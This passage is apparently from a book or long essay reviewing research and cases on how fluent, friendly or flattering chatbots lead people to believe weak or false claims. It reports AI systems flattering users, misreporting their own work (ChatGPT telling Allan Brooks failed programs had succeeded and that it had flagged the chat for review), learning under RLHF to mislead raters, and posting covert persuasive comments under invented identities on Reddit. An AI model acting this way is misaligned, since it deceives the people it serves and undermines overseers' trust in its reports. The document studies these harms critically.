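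It would be natural to conclude that the polish has made her worse at telling good arguments from bad. But she may simply have become more lenient. If every argument looks a little better than before, more of them will meet her standard, and many of the new ones will be weak because she was already accepting most of the sound ones. Psychologists separate leniency from discernment with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

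d′ = z(share of sound arguments accepted) − z(share of weak arguments accepted).

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. A reader who can't tell sound arguments from weak ones has a d′ of 0, no matter how many arguments she accepts.

| Reader | Sound accepted (of 50) | Weak accepted (of 50) | Sound share of accepted | d′ |
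|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before polishing | 40 | 10 | 80% | 1.68 |
| After polishing | 46 | 25 | 65% | 1.41 |
| If she had only become more lenient | about 48 | 25 | 66% | 1.68 |
| If she had only become less discerning | 35 | 15 | 70% | 1.05 |

The reader has become somewhat worse at telling sound ideas from weak ones, with her d′ falling from 1.68 to 1.41. But most of the drop in the share of accepted ideas that are sound comes from her lower standard. If she had lowered her standard but still told ideas apart as well as before, that share would still have dropped to 66 per cent.

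She can correct leniency by being stricter with everything that reads well. With a d′ of 1.41, she could go back to accepting 50 arguments, of which about 38 would be sound, raising the sound share to 76 per cent. Being stricter won't recover the rest of the loss, because some weak arguments now look as good to her as sound ones. For those she needs a different kind of check, such as looking up the facts.

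A researcher could easily miss the change in the last row. That reader accepts 50 arguments both before and after, so her average approval stays the same even though she is choosing much less well. To show that good writing hides weak ideas, an experiment therefore has to include both sound and weak material and report the results for each separately.

### A friendly manner

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar (2026) told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a list, and every answer contained false information. Some people used a chatty version that, according to Digital Trends, made small talk, remembered details and typed out its replies gradually. The others got instant, impersonal replies.

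People found false information more credible from the chatty version, even when the information was absurd. One claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy, Maggie Liao recalls in McVerry (2026), *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, published by Pennsylvania State University. She and Sundar think the friendly manner worked by weakening people's usual assumption that machines are rigid and lack judgement.

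The researchers also tested ways of prompting people to check the answer. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, another could press a button to verify it, and a third had to press the button before continuing. The rest saw neither the icon nor the button. The icon alone did not lower the answer's credibility, which fell only among people who pressed the button. Nearly half of those given the choice pressed it, but they may already have been suspicious, which would exaggerate the benefit of checking. Making everyone press the button avoids this problem, but it would be tiresome in a chatbot that people use all day.

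Because everyone received false information, we can't tell whether friendliness made people worse at distinguishing true advice from false or only more willing to believe any advice. It might have made true advice more credible by the same amount. A doctor's good bedside manner also makes advice more credible, which isn't a problem when the advice is right.

An experiment on memory did include both true and false material. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read a news article. One group then did nothing more with it, two groups read an AI-written summary of it, and two discussed it with a chatbot. In each pair, one group got an honest version and the other got a version that slipped in false details. According to the Russian-language news site NEWSru.co.il, the memory test that followed had 15 questions, ten about things that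 were in the article and five about things that were not.

People who had talked to the misleading chatbot "remembered" the most false details, significantly more than those who had read the misleading summary. They also remembered the fewest true details, so their memory of the article had become less accurate. If they had only become more likely to answer "yes", they would have said "yes" to more of the true details as well as the false ones. They were also less confident in their correct answers.

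It is less clear whether the misleading summary did any harm. Pataranutaporn and colleagues say in their abstract that it increased false memories, but according to NEWSru.co.il the increase was small enough to be due to chance. Each group had only 36 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The experiment also doesn't show exactly what made the chat worse. People have to reply in a conversation, and they may think about a false detail for longer than if they read it once in a summary.

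According to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, people took the test straight afterwards, had no personal interest in the articles and could not consult other sources. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), a related experiment on interviewing witnesses, suggests that such false memories can last. A chatbot suggested false details about a robbery, such as that the robbers had come by car, and responded to answers in ways that could reinforce the mistake. It produced nearly three times as many false memories as a control condition and about 1.7 times as many as a survey with misleading questions. A week later, 36.8 per cent of responses in the chatbot group still reflected false memories.

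### Explanations that come with an answer

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers, and the reasons can sound good whether or not the answer is right. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of these reasons in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They asked 320 people to judge, from short descriptions of real students or workers, whether each student had passed a course or each worker earned more than a certain amount. Everyone also saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 70 per cent of the time. Some saw the prediction alone, while others also saw an explanation that the researchers had asked the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The predictions were the same in every style.

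People followed the model more often when it gave a neutral paragraph of reasons than when it gave no explanation. The persuasive style had a similar but less certain effect. The extremely persuasive style did no better, perhaps because its exaggerations put people off.

People's accuracy hardly changed, even though following a model that is right 70 per cent of the time should have made them more accurate. Marusich and colleagues then looked at right and wrong predictions separately. People who saw no explanation had been fairly good at noticing when to overrule the model. With an explanation, people followed the model more often, and much of the increase was on wrong predictions. This looks like lost discernment, as in the last row of the table above, but the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, and it needs repeating. They had predicted that persuasive explanations would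 make people less accurate, and they found no such effect.

Other experiments give similar results. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), Mark Steyvers and colleagues tested 301 people and found that longer explanations made them more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The paper also raises the plausible worry that readers of a fluent explanation may think they have understood the subject when they have understood only the sentences. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered more questions correctly after seeing an AI's answer, getting 49.8 per cent right. After also seeing its explanation, they were more confident but got 48.8 per cent right. The reported statistics suggest a small sample of about 27 people.

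Explanations don't always have this effect. *Show me the evidence* (2026) studied people who checked facts with an AI that sometimes gave wrong advice. The AI's explanations quoted the relevant evidence and set out how it supported the verdict. People who saw them were no more likely to follow wrong advice than people who saw no explanation. Earlier studies had found that smooth summaries of the reasoning could mislead people. The researchers suggest that people can spot a bad inference more easily when the evidence is next to it. If this holds up, giving readers something to check matters more than how well an explanation reads. For example, a café plan that listed the rent, the price of a coffee and the number of passers-by would let a banker do the sum himself.

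### Papers, cover letters and research ideas

Scientific papers allow a test on a much larger scale, because other experts judge them. Many scientists now use language models to improve their drafts. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), people compared scientific texts written by humans with versions that a model had improved. They tended to prefer the improved versions, especially for clarity and excitement. For a substantial share of the texts, though, they preferred the original or had no clear preference. Some had a low opinion of AI writing, but most were not sure which text was which. The experiment shows that better prose can raise ratings when the research is the same, but not whether weak research gains more from it than strong research.

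Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before a journal has accepted them. They estimated from the wording of each abstract whether AI had helped to write it. They measured the complexity of the writing by the length of its sentences and words, and used publication in a journal or conference as a rough sign of quality. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers written without AI, but a lower chance among papers written with it. They found the same pattern in referees' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a large machine-learning conference.

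Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-written language often disguises weak research. Their data support a more limited conclusion, that sophisticated prose, once a slight sign of careful work, has become a less reliable one. They identified weak papers by the decisions of referees and editors, who therefore can't have been completely fooled.

There are other reasons for caution. Long sentences are not the same as good writing, and they are harder to read, whereas the fluency experiments tested the effect of easy reading. Scientists who rely heavily on AI may differ from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure. The detection method is imperfect, and the data stop in June 2024. One benefit was that scientists who began using AI posted many more papers. The increase was largest among those with Asian names, many of whom probably write in English as a second language. If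 some of them had good ideas but poor English, polish helped readers see the ideas.

Employers have lost a similar shortcut. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied an online freelance marketplace that gave some users an AI tool for writing cover letters. The letters became better tailored to each job, but the correlation between a well-tailored letter and a reply from the employer immediately fell by 52 per cent, and by more among experienced employers. Employers paid more attention to applicants' work histories instead. The bank manager in Adams's novel should have done roughly the same, but these employers hired repeatedly and could look at a record of past work, while someone judging a single business plan has neither advantage.

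In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested research ideas by having people carry them out. In an earlier experiment, experts had rated research proposals by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as more novel than proposals by human researchers. Si and colleagues randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out one proposal each, 24 by the model and 19 by people. The researchers spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper about the result. Fifty-eight experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. The scores below are out of ten.

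| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell much more than scores for the human ones on every measure. The AI ideas ended up with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, that final gap could be due to chance. Their larger drop is much harder to explain by chance.

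The reviewers' comments suggest why this happened. When they read the proposals, they often assumed that the method would work and judged how interesting it would be if it did. Once they had results, they noticed weak experiments, missing comparisons and high computing costs. The AI proposals also tended to promise more than researchers could practically deliver. One proposed having native speakers of several languages rate a model's answers, which a reviewer thought could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used automatic ratings instead to save money and time, and a reviewer then complained about the lack of human judgement. Six AI ideas had a planned human evaluation dropped in this way, but when Si and colleagues excluded those six, the scores for AI ideas still fell significantly more than those for human ideas.

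Prose style can't account for much of this result, though it is often taken as proof that fluent writing made poor ideas look good. In the earlier experiment, the team had used a language model to rewrite all the proposals, human and AI, in a common style. The AI proposals apparently led at first because they described plausible, ambitious projects whose flaws nobody could see until someone tried them. Experts were not much good at judging the human proposals in advance either, since scores before and after were only weakly related in most cases. The ideas were all for new ways of prompting language models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, so newer systems working in other fields might do better or worse.

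### Training that rewards convincing wrong answers

A model trained on people's ratings could also learn to make weak answers convincing, because raters don't always spot mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this in an influential paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write computer programs. Because live human ratings would have been too expensive, they scored the answers about stories with a reward model, which is a separate model trained to imitate human ratings. They scored the programs with two simple tests like those people write when they check code.

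Wen and colleagues then paid people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program. People approved the models' work more often after the models were trained, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the work was hardly more correct. On the story questions, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41 to 65 per cent with one reward model and from 47 to 70 per cent with another. For the programs it rose from 30 to 48 per cent. With one of the reward models, people misjudged 58.5 per cent of the story answers after the training, which is worse than random guessing.

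Before training, a model arguing for a wrong answer often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, it argued more consistently and made up evidence that people found more believable. Its programs, by contrast, became harder to read, with fewer separate parts and more tangled logic. People gave up trying to follow them and relied on a few quick tests, which the faulty programs often passed, so bad writing can hide mistakes too.

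The experiment had serious flaws, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut most of the stories short during training. In about 86 to 88 per cent of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information for the model to work out the right answer. The reward models were not given the story at all, so they could not reward an answer for being correct, and the model could improve its score only by making its answers more convincing.

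Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with one of the two reward models, using a newer language model and giving both programs the full story. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent instead of staying flat. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that access to the full story made most of the difference. They did not test the other reward model this way or repeat the part with human judges. They also found that the code cut short about a third of the programming problems, but doubted that this explained most of the effect there.

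In a reply that Chandna and colleagues published with their critique, Wen and colleagues stand by their claim. They argue that many companies also cut text short to save computing power, and that they deliberately kept the story from the reward model because real raters don't have time to read long documents either. The second argument has some merit, since a rater who sees a summary of a 90-page contract is in much the same position as a reward model that was not given the story. But most developers would try to avoid training a model on questions it cannot answer, and the original paper had presented its method as standard practice.

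The critique doesn't change the finding that human judges accepted more wrong answers after the training, but it does undermine the claim that *ordinary* training has this effect. The experiment is better evidence that training on ratings will teach a model to be convincing if neither the model nor the rater has the means to get the answer right. Chandna and colleagues accept that the risk is real in principle, and say that companies have already run into it when training chatbots on user feedback.

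The models that Liang and colleagues trained for user satisfaction changed in a similar way. After training, more than 80 per cent of a model's answers in a simulated marketplace got the top rating, far more than before, but the answers also contained more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to mislead).

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a different reward, based on whether their answers were correct. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

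## Cases from everyday use

### A science model that lasted three days

On 15 November 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Meta put Galactica, a language model for scientists, online. Meta had trained it on 48 million papers, textbooks, encyclopaedia entries and other scientific texts, and promised that it could summarise research and write encyclopaedia articles. Visitors soon got it to write a history of bears in space and a paper on the benefits of eating crushed glass. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked it about subjects he knew and complained that its answers were wrong or biased but "sounded right and authoritative". Meta took the demonstration down after three days.

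Screenshots preserve what Galactica wrote, but there is no well-known case of a reader who believed it. The people who posted the examples were looking for mistakes, and hardly anyone would believe the text about bears in space. Black's complaint matters more, because only a specialist would notice a wrong answer about his field. Nobody had asked Galactica to flatter its users or argue a case, so this was an almost pure case of the indifference worry. Experts caught the problem within days because the model was public and they were competing to expose its mistakes, but nobody checks answers that way when one person asks a chatbot a question at home.

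### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version praised almost any idea, including delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). One Reddit user said it had told him his joke plan to sell excrement on a stick was genius and had encouraged him to invest $30,000 in it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

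OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of the cause. OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes give an answer a thumbs-up because it agrees with them. OpenAI thinks this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

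OpenAI released the new version even though some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. The company's automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the version liked it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and it trusted the users' approval over the testers' unease. It later called this "the wrong call". Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

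OpenAI's account is fairly credible because it embarrasses the company, but outsiders can't check how much each change contributed. The episode is also the clearest real example of the danger that Wen and colleagues had tried to reproduce with small models. The new signal was well meant, like the safety rule in Asimov's "Liar!", since OpenAI was trying to listen to its users. Neither OpenAI's account nor the press reports show how many people acted on bad advice during those few days.

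OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o, which it described as more balanced. About a week later, Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT a question about pi.

### Allan Brooks and his new mathematics

Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter who lived outside Toronto, had no history of mental illness. He had used ChatGPT for years, for recipes and for advice during his divorce, and had come to trust it. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a reprint of an August 2025 New York Times investigation, tells his story using a complete copy of his chats. Over three weeks he wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million.

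It started on 6 May, when Brooks's eight-year-old son showed him a video about pi. Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number, and later remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript for the newspaper, thought the chatbot's tone changed here from mostly accurate to flattering. By midnight ChatGPT was describing Brooks's vague idea about numbers and time as revolutionary. Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT said he was "not even remotely crazy". He had not finished high school, but ChatGPT pointed out that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education.

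ChatGPT, which Brooks had named Lawrence, called the theory chronoarithmics and suggested commercial uses for it. It wrote computer programs to test the theory, and when these made little progress, it claimed they had succeeded. It then told Brooks that he had broken the encryption that protects global payments and had to warn people. He sent messages drafted by ChatGPT to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian authorities and many computer security experts. Only one person answered. ChatGPT said that the others were silent because the findings were so serious, and that a security agency was probably watching him.

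The newspaper asked Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, to look at the work. He said it mixed technical and looser meanings of the same words, a problem a mathematician would notice at once but Brooks could not. Tao thought the chatbot's long, polished replies, often in numbered lists, made the work look rigorous.

Other people had mixed success in bringing Brooks back to reality. His best friend told him he might be onto something, and later admitted to having been a little jealous. His older brother told him to snap out of it. *Man vs. Machine*, a long article in Toronto Life (Milton, 2026), reports that Brooks told ChatGPT his brother was worried about delusions of grandeur. ChatGPT's reply included a section headed "Why you're not experiencing delusions of grandeur" and an offer to help him write a simpler version of the theory for his brother. By then Brooks was spending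 more than ten hours a day on ChatGPT and checking the street for a black van.

Brooks never fully stopped doubting the theory. He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him every time. Milton reports that he also described the theory to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which replied that if it were viable, he would have a mind almost without precedent in human history. The reply was conditional, but it did not help him. On 24 May, after dozens of astronomers had also ignored him, he tried Gemini again. He had realised that his earlier questions were leading, so he described the situation as hypothetical and asked how likely the discovery was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". For half an hour Brooks copied each chatbot's messages to the other, until ChatGPT admitted that the whole thing was invented.

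The New York Times reporters attribute Gemini's success to its fresh start, since it received the whole far-fetched story in one message, while ChatGPT had built it up gradually. They tested this by giving parts of the conversation to Gemini and Anthropic's Claude and asking each to continue. Both encouraged Brooks much as ChatGPT had. But if Milton is right about the first attempt with Gemini, a fresh start wasn't enough, and the wording of the question mattered too, because by asking about the chance of error Brooks was finally asking for the case against his discovery.

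Brooks demanded that ChatGPT report itself to OpenAI, and it told him that it had marked the conversation for human review, which was also false. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, read this exchange and knew that ChatGPT had no such ability. He still found its claims so convincing that he asked the company whether it had added one, which it had not. Adler also ran OpenAI's own detection tools on a conversation of more than 200 messages. Milton reports that the tools marked 86 per cent of the chatbot's messages as unwavering agreement and 91 per cent as flattering Brooks for being unique.

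Few cases of this kind are as well documented. The complete transcript leaves little doubt about what ChatGPT wrote, but not about how much of what happened to Brooks was caused by ChatGPT. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages for the newspaper saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, and considered Brooks's cannabis use significant. Brooks said he had smoked for decades without trouble, and his therapist did not think he was psychotic. Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025, so he now has a financial interest in blaming the company, though he wrote his angry messages to ChatGPT long before he sued. OpenAI called his experience heartbreaking, and had not filed a defence when Milton's article appeared in March 2026.

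Michigan Public (2026) reports that a man named James, who believed he had to rescue his chatbot, read about Brooks in the newspaper and realised within a few paragraphs that the same thing had happened to him.

### How a user and a chatbot make each other surer

Brooks's conversations followed a loop. He proposed an idea, and ChatGPT praised it and added technical terms, results and uses. Brooks took these additions as findings and built his next idea on them. This made his next message more confident, and ChatGPT replied with even more confidence.

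A chatbot takes part in this loop partly because its training favours agreement. It also chooses each word based on the conversation so far, so enthusiasm in its earlier replies makes more of it likely. Toner compares chatbots to improvising actors, who keep adding to the scene. After a hundred messages about a world-changing discovery, advice to go to bed would not fit the scene. In early 2025 OpenAI also let ChatGPT recall earlier chats, so opening a new conversation no longer guaranteed a clean start. Dohnány and colleagues simulated a user and a chatbot strengthening each other's belief, and showed that this can happen in principle, but not how often it does.

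The user doesn't have to be foolish. The rule for updating beliefs that applied to the bank manager applies here too:

odds after *n* reassurances = odds before × (chance of reassurance if the idea is sound ÷ chance if it is not)ⁿ.

Brooks might have become nearly certain of his theory by reasoning sensibly from a single mistake about what kind of adviser ChatGPT was. Suppose he gave the theory starting odds of 1 to 1,000 and assumed ChatGPT was twice as likely to reassure him about a sound theory as about an unsound one. Ten reassurances would have raised the odds to about even, and 20 to about 1,000 to 1. He got more than 50. But the assumption was wrong. If a chatbot reassures everybody, whether or not their theories are sound, even 50 reassurances should leave the odds unchanged. The calculation also treats each answer as new evidence, whereas Brooks was asking the same adviser the same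 question.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) suggests that this can happen without any false statements. Batista and Griffiths adapted an old puzzle in which people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and have to work out the rule behind them. Most people guess something like "even numbers going up by two". If they then learn that 8, 10, 12 also fits, they grow more confident, although the rule may be much broader, such as "any three rising numbers". In the experiment, 557 people worked on a version of the puzzle with chatbots that gave different kinds of feedback. An ordinary chatbot hindered discovery of the rule and raised confidence about as much as one told to be sycophantic. People found the rule five times as often when the examples were drawn at random from all those that fitted it. A flattering chatbot's examples can all be correct and still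 teach the user nothing, because they are bound to fit what the user already thought.

### Experiments on flattery

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the advice chatbots give about quarrels and other personal problems. The 11 models they tested endorsed what users had done, or planned to do, 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged all of the writers to be in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side 51 per cent of the time on average.

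The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being in one of these disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to a flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who talked to a critical one, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise mend the relationship. The differences were larger in the imagined disputes. In letters to the other person in the quarrel, 75 per cent of people who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received support.

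People rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more willing to go back to the flattering chatbot for advice. Many described it as objective, fair or honest, and those who thought their adviser was objective were more strongly affected. Mercier argues that vigilant listeners consider whether a speaker has their interests at heart, and a chatbot that takes their side seems to pass that test easily.

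Neither a warm, human tone nor being told that the reply came from an AI changed how right people felt they were. The result for labels agrees with what Gallegos and colleagues found for policy messages. The result for tone seems to conflict with Liao and Sundar's finding that a chatty manner made false health advice more credible, but people judging a health claim had little besides manner to go by, whereas people in a quarrel were also being told that they were right.

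The main weakness of these experiments is that every reply either supported or criticised the user, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure. Cheng and colleagues had looked for a neutral reply, but people often took neutrality as approval. In the experiment about real quarrels, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some of the people the chatbot made more confident may have been in the right. The imagined disputes avoid this problem because Reddit users had already judged them, although those users had their own ideas of good behaviour.

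University of Arizona News' *Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* describes a test at the university in which researchers repeated false statements to seven models over long conversations. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to affirm the statements and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. Some models went back and forth, rejecting a statement and then accepting it later in the same conversation. Four of the seven corrected all their errors when the researchers gave them a second chance.

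Every model was easier to persuade on obscure subjects. This weakness matters because users are least able to notice mistakes on those subjects, and a newly invented theory is an extreme case. But the results are a poor guide to current chatbots, because the work took three years and all seven models were out of date by the time it appeared in September 2026. DeepSeek-R1's rating as the easiest to persuade is also hard to interpret, because it was based largely on sarcastic answers that the researchers could not classify reliably.

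### The secret experiment on Reddit

People who volunteer for a study know they are being watched. Researchers at the University of Zurich avoided that problem by not telling anyone about their experiment on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes the poster's mind, they award it a symbol called a delta. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers used accounts that looked like those of ordinary users to post more than 1,700 comments written by language models.

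Some comments answered only the post. Others were tailored to age, sex, politics and other traits that a second model had guessed from the author's earlier posts. A third type imitated comments that had earned deltas. According to the researchers' unpublished draft, 17 per cent of the general comments won a delta, compared with 18 per cent of the personalised ones, 9 per cent of the imitations and about 3 per cent of human comments. They conclude that the models were three to six times as persuasive as people.

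The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, and its members were furious. They had not agreed to take part, and the forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments. The models had written some comments as invented people, including a male rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. The researchers had falsely told the models that the users had consented. A university ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but its advice was not binding. The researchers defended the experiment, saying that they had checked each comment for harm before posting it and that the subject was important enough to justify the deception. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university gave the lead researcher a formal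 warning, and the team agreed not to publish.

The figures therefore never went through peer review, and they would be weak evidence even if they had. The researchers randomly assigned posts to the three types of AI comment, but not to human commenters. The 3 per cent figure covers everyone who writes on the forum, including people who arrive after the poster has left or who write a single careless line. A delta doesn't measure how far somebody's opinion moved, and people who visit this forum have asked for their minds to be changed. The researchers also left out posts that their writers later deleted, and nobody knows whether this favoured the AI comments.

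The invented lives are a further problem because readers cannot check them. If someone who says he was raped argues that people misunderstand rape, his experience is evidence. Members may have awarded deltas for the lie as much as for the argument, and a dishonest human could have told the same lie. A fairer test would have compared the models with people who were also free to invent a past. The comparison among the AI comments is more trustworthy because it was randomised, and it found that personalisation made almost no difference, as in the laboratory experiments. According to the draft, members never raised the suspicion that AI had written the comments, which at least shows that such comments can pass unnoticed in a forum where people enjoy finding faults in arguments.

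### What large collections of conversations show

Vivid cases don't show how common the problem is. Newspapers report the worst ones, and with hundreds of millions of people using chatbots, some would develop delusions in any given week even if chatbots had no effect.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically, according to the users or their families. Nine of the 19 had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light. One died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot. The researchers used a language model to label every message. On a sample, its labels agreed with those of human readers about 78 per cent of the time.

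In more than a third of their messages, the chatbots told users that they or their ideas had grand significance. In about a fifth, the chatbots presented themselves as having feelings or consciousness. Conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. This might mean that romance keeps people talking, or that people who would have talked for a long time anyway are more likely to get to romance.

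Moore and colleagues also found sycophancy in most of the chatbots' messages, though the paper gives the share as more than 70 per cent in one place and more than 80 in another. They counted summarising what the user had just said as sycophancy, and chatbots do that in ordinary conversations, so the figure is less striking than it looks. They had no comparison group of users who came to no harm and left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, so the study describes these spirals but doesn't show how they differ from other conversations or how often they happen.

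Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, come closer to estimating a rate. They used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, without reading users' messages. In 0.076 per cent, or about one in 1,300, they found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion or invented information. In 0.048 per cent, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief. This is probably an underestimate, since people rarely come back to tell a chatbot that it misled them. Milder problems were more common and varied by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk to the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

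The rate is per conversation, so the share of users affected depends on how the severe cases are spread among them. If the cases fell at random, someone who had ten conversations a week would have about a one in three chance of having at least one in a year. They almost certainly don't fall at random. Brooks had thousands of exchanges about one delusion. If most cases come from a few people like him, a much smaller share of users is affected, but each of them is much worse off.

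Claude most often distorted reality by agreeing with what the user already thought, and next most often by giving precise answers to questions that nobody could answer. It invented facts less often, and seldom argued anyone into a strange belief they weren't already inclined toward. Users most often sought agreement and built on it when they got it. In most of the patterns that Sharma and colleagues identified, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the risky ones got more thumbs-up than average. OpenAI had added this kind of rating to its training in April 2025.

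This makes it hard to say how much harm the chatbots caused. Someone already convinced that his neighbours are spying on him may seek out a chatbot that agrees, and without one he might have found an online forum that did the same. Brooks's friends encouraged him as well. But forum members may lose patience or change the subject, whereas a chatbot will continue on the same subject at any hour. To measure the chatbot's effect, researchers would have to compare similar people with and without one, or follow users over time. As a step towards this, Morrin and colleagues (2026) propose a system in which patients could donate their chats for researchers to link with their health records.

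The companies hold most of the evidence. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million users, that would be about 560,000 people a week, but the estimate doesn't show how many would have been ill anyway. Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Adler's warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them. The same caution applies to the study by Sharma and colleagues, because its first two authors work for Anthropic and it used one Claude model to grade conversations with others. However, the study also reported findings that don't reflect well on the company, namely that the risks seemed to rise during 2025 and that users liked the riskier conversations.

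### Chatbots in real elections

Campaigns have begun to use AI that talks to voters, but nobody has shown that it changed a result. In December 2023 Shamaine Daniels, who was running in a Democratic primary for Congress, used an AI caller named Ashley to phone thousands of voters in Pennsylvania. Ashley had a deliberately robotic voice and told people it was an AI. Daniels lost the primary the following April. Her defeat is almost no evidence of whether the calls helped, because she might have done worse without them, and her campaign did not publish a comparison of voters who got a call with those who didn't.

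Far more voters have gone to a chatbot themselves. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) estimated from a national survey that as many as 13 per cent of eligible British voters used one for political information in the week before the general election of July 2024. In related experiments with 2,858 people, those who asked a chatbot about political issues came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, and their knowledge improved as much as that of people who searched the internet. The chatbots answered questions rather than arguing for a side, which is how most voters seem to use them. The result is good news about ordinary use, but it does not cover chatbots set up to persuade.

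Chatbots can also favour a party when nobody has asked them to. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority gave several chatbots the views of invented voters and asked which party suited each voter. In more than half of cases the chatbots named either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks–PvdA, whatever the voter's views. The authority warned people not to use chatbots for voting advice. The chatbots' bias resembles the accidental influence that Altman described to Cowen, though the authority tested only what the chatbots recommended, not how people responded. Both parties lost seats. They might have lost more without the chatbots' recommendations, but we can't know from the result because ballots are secret and no one had randomly assigned voters to use a chatbot or not.
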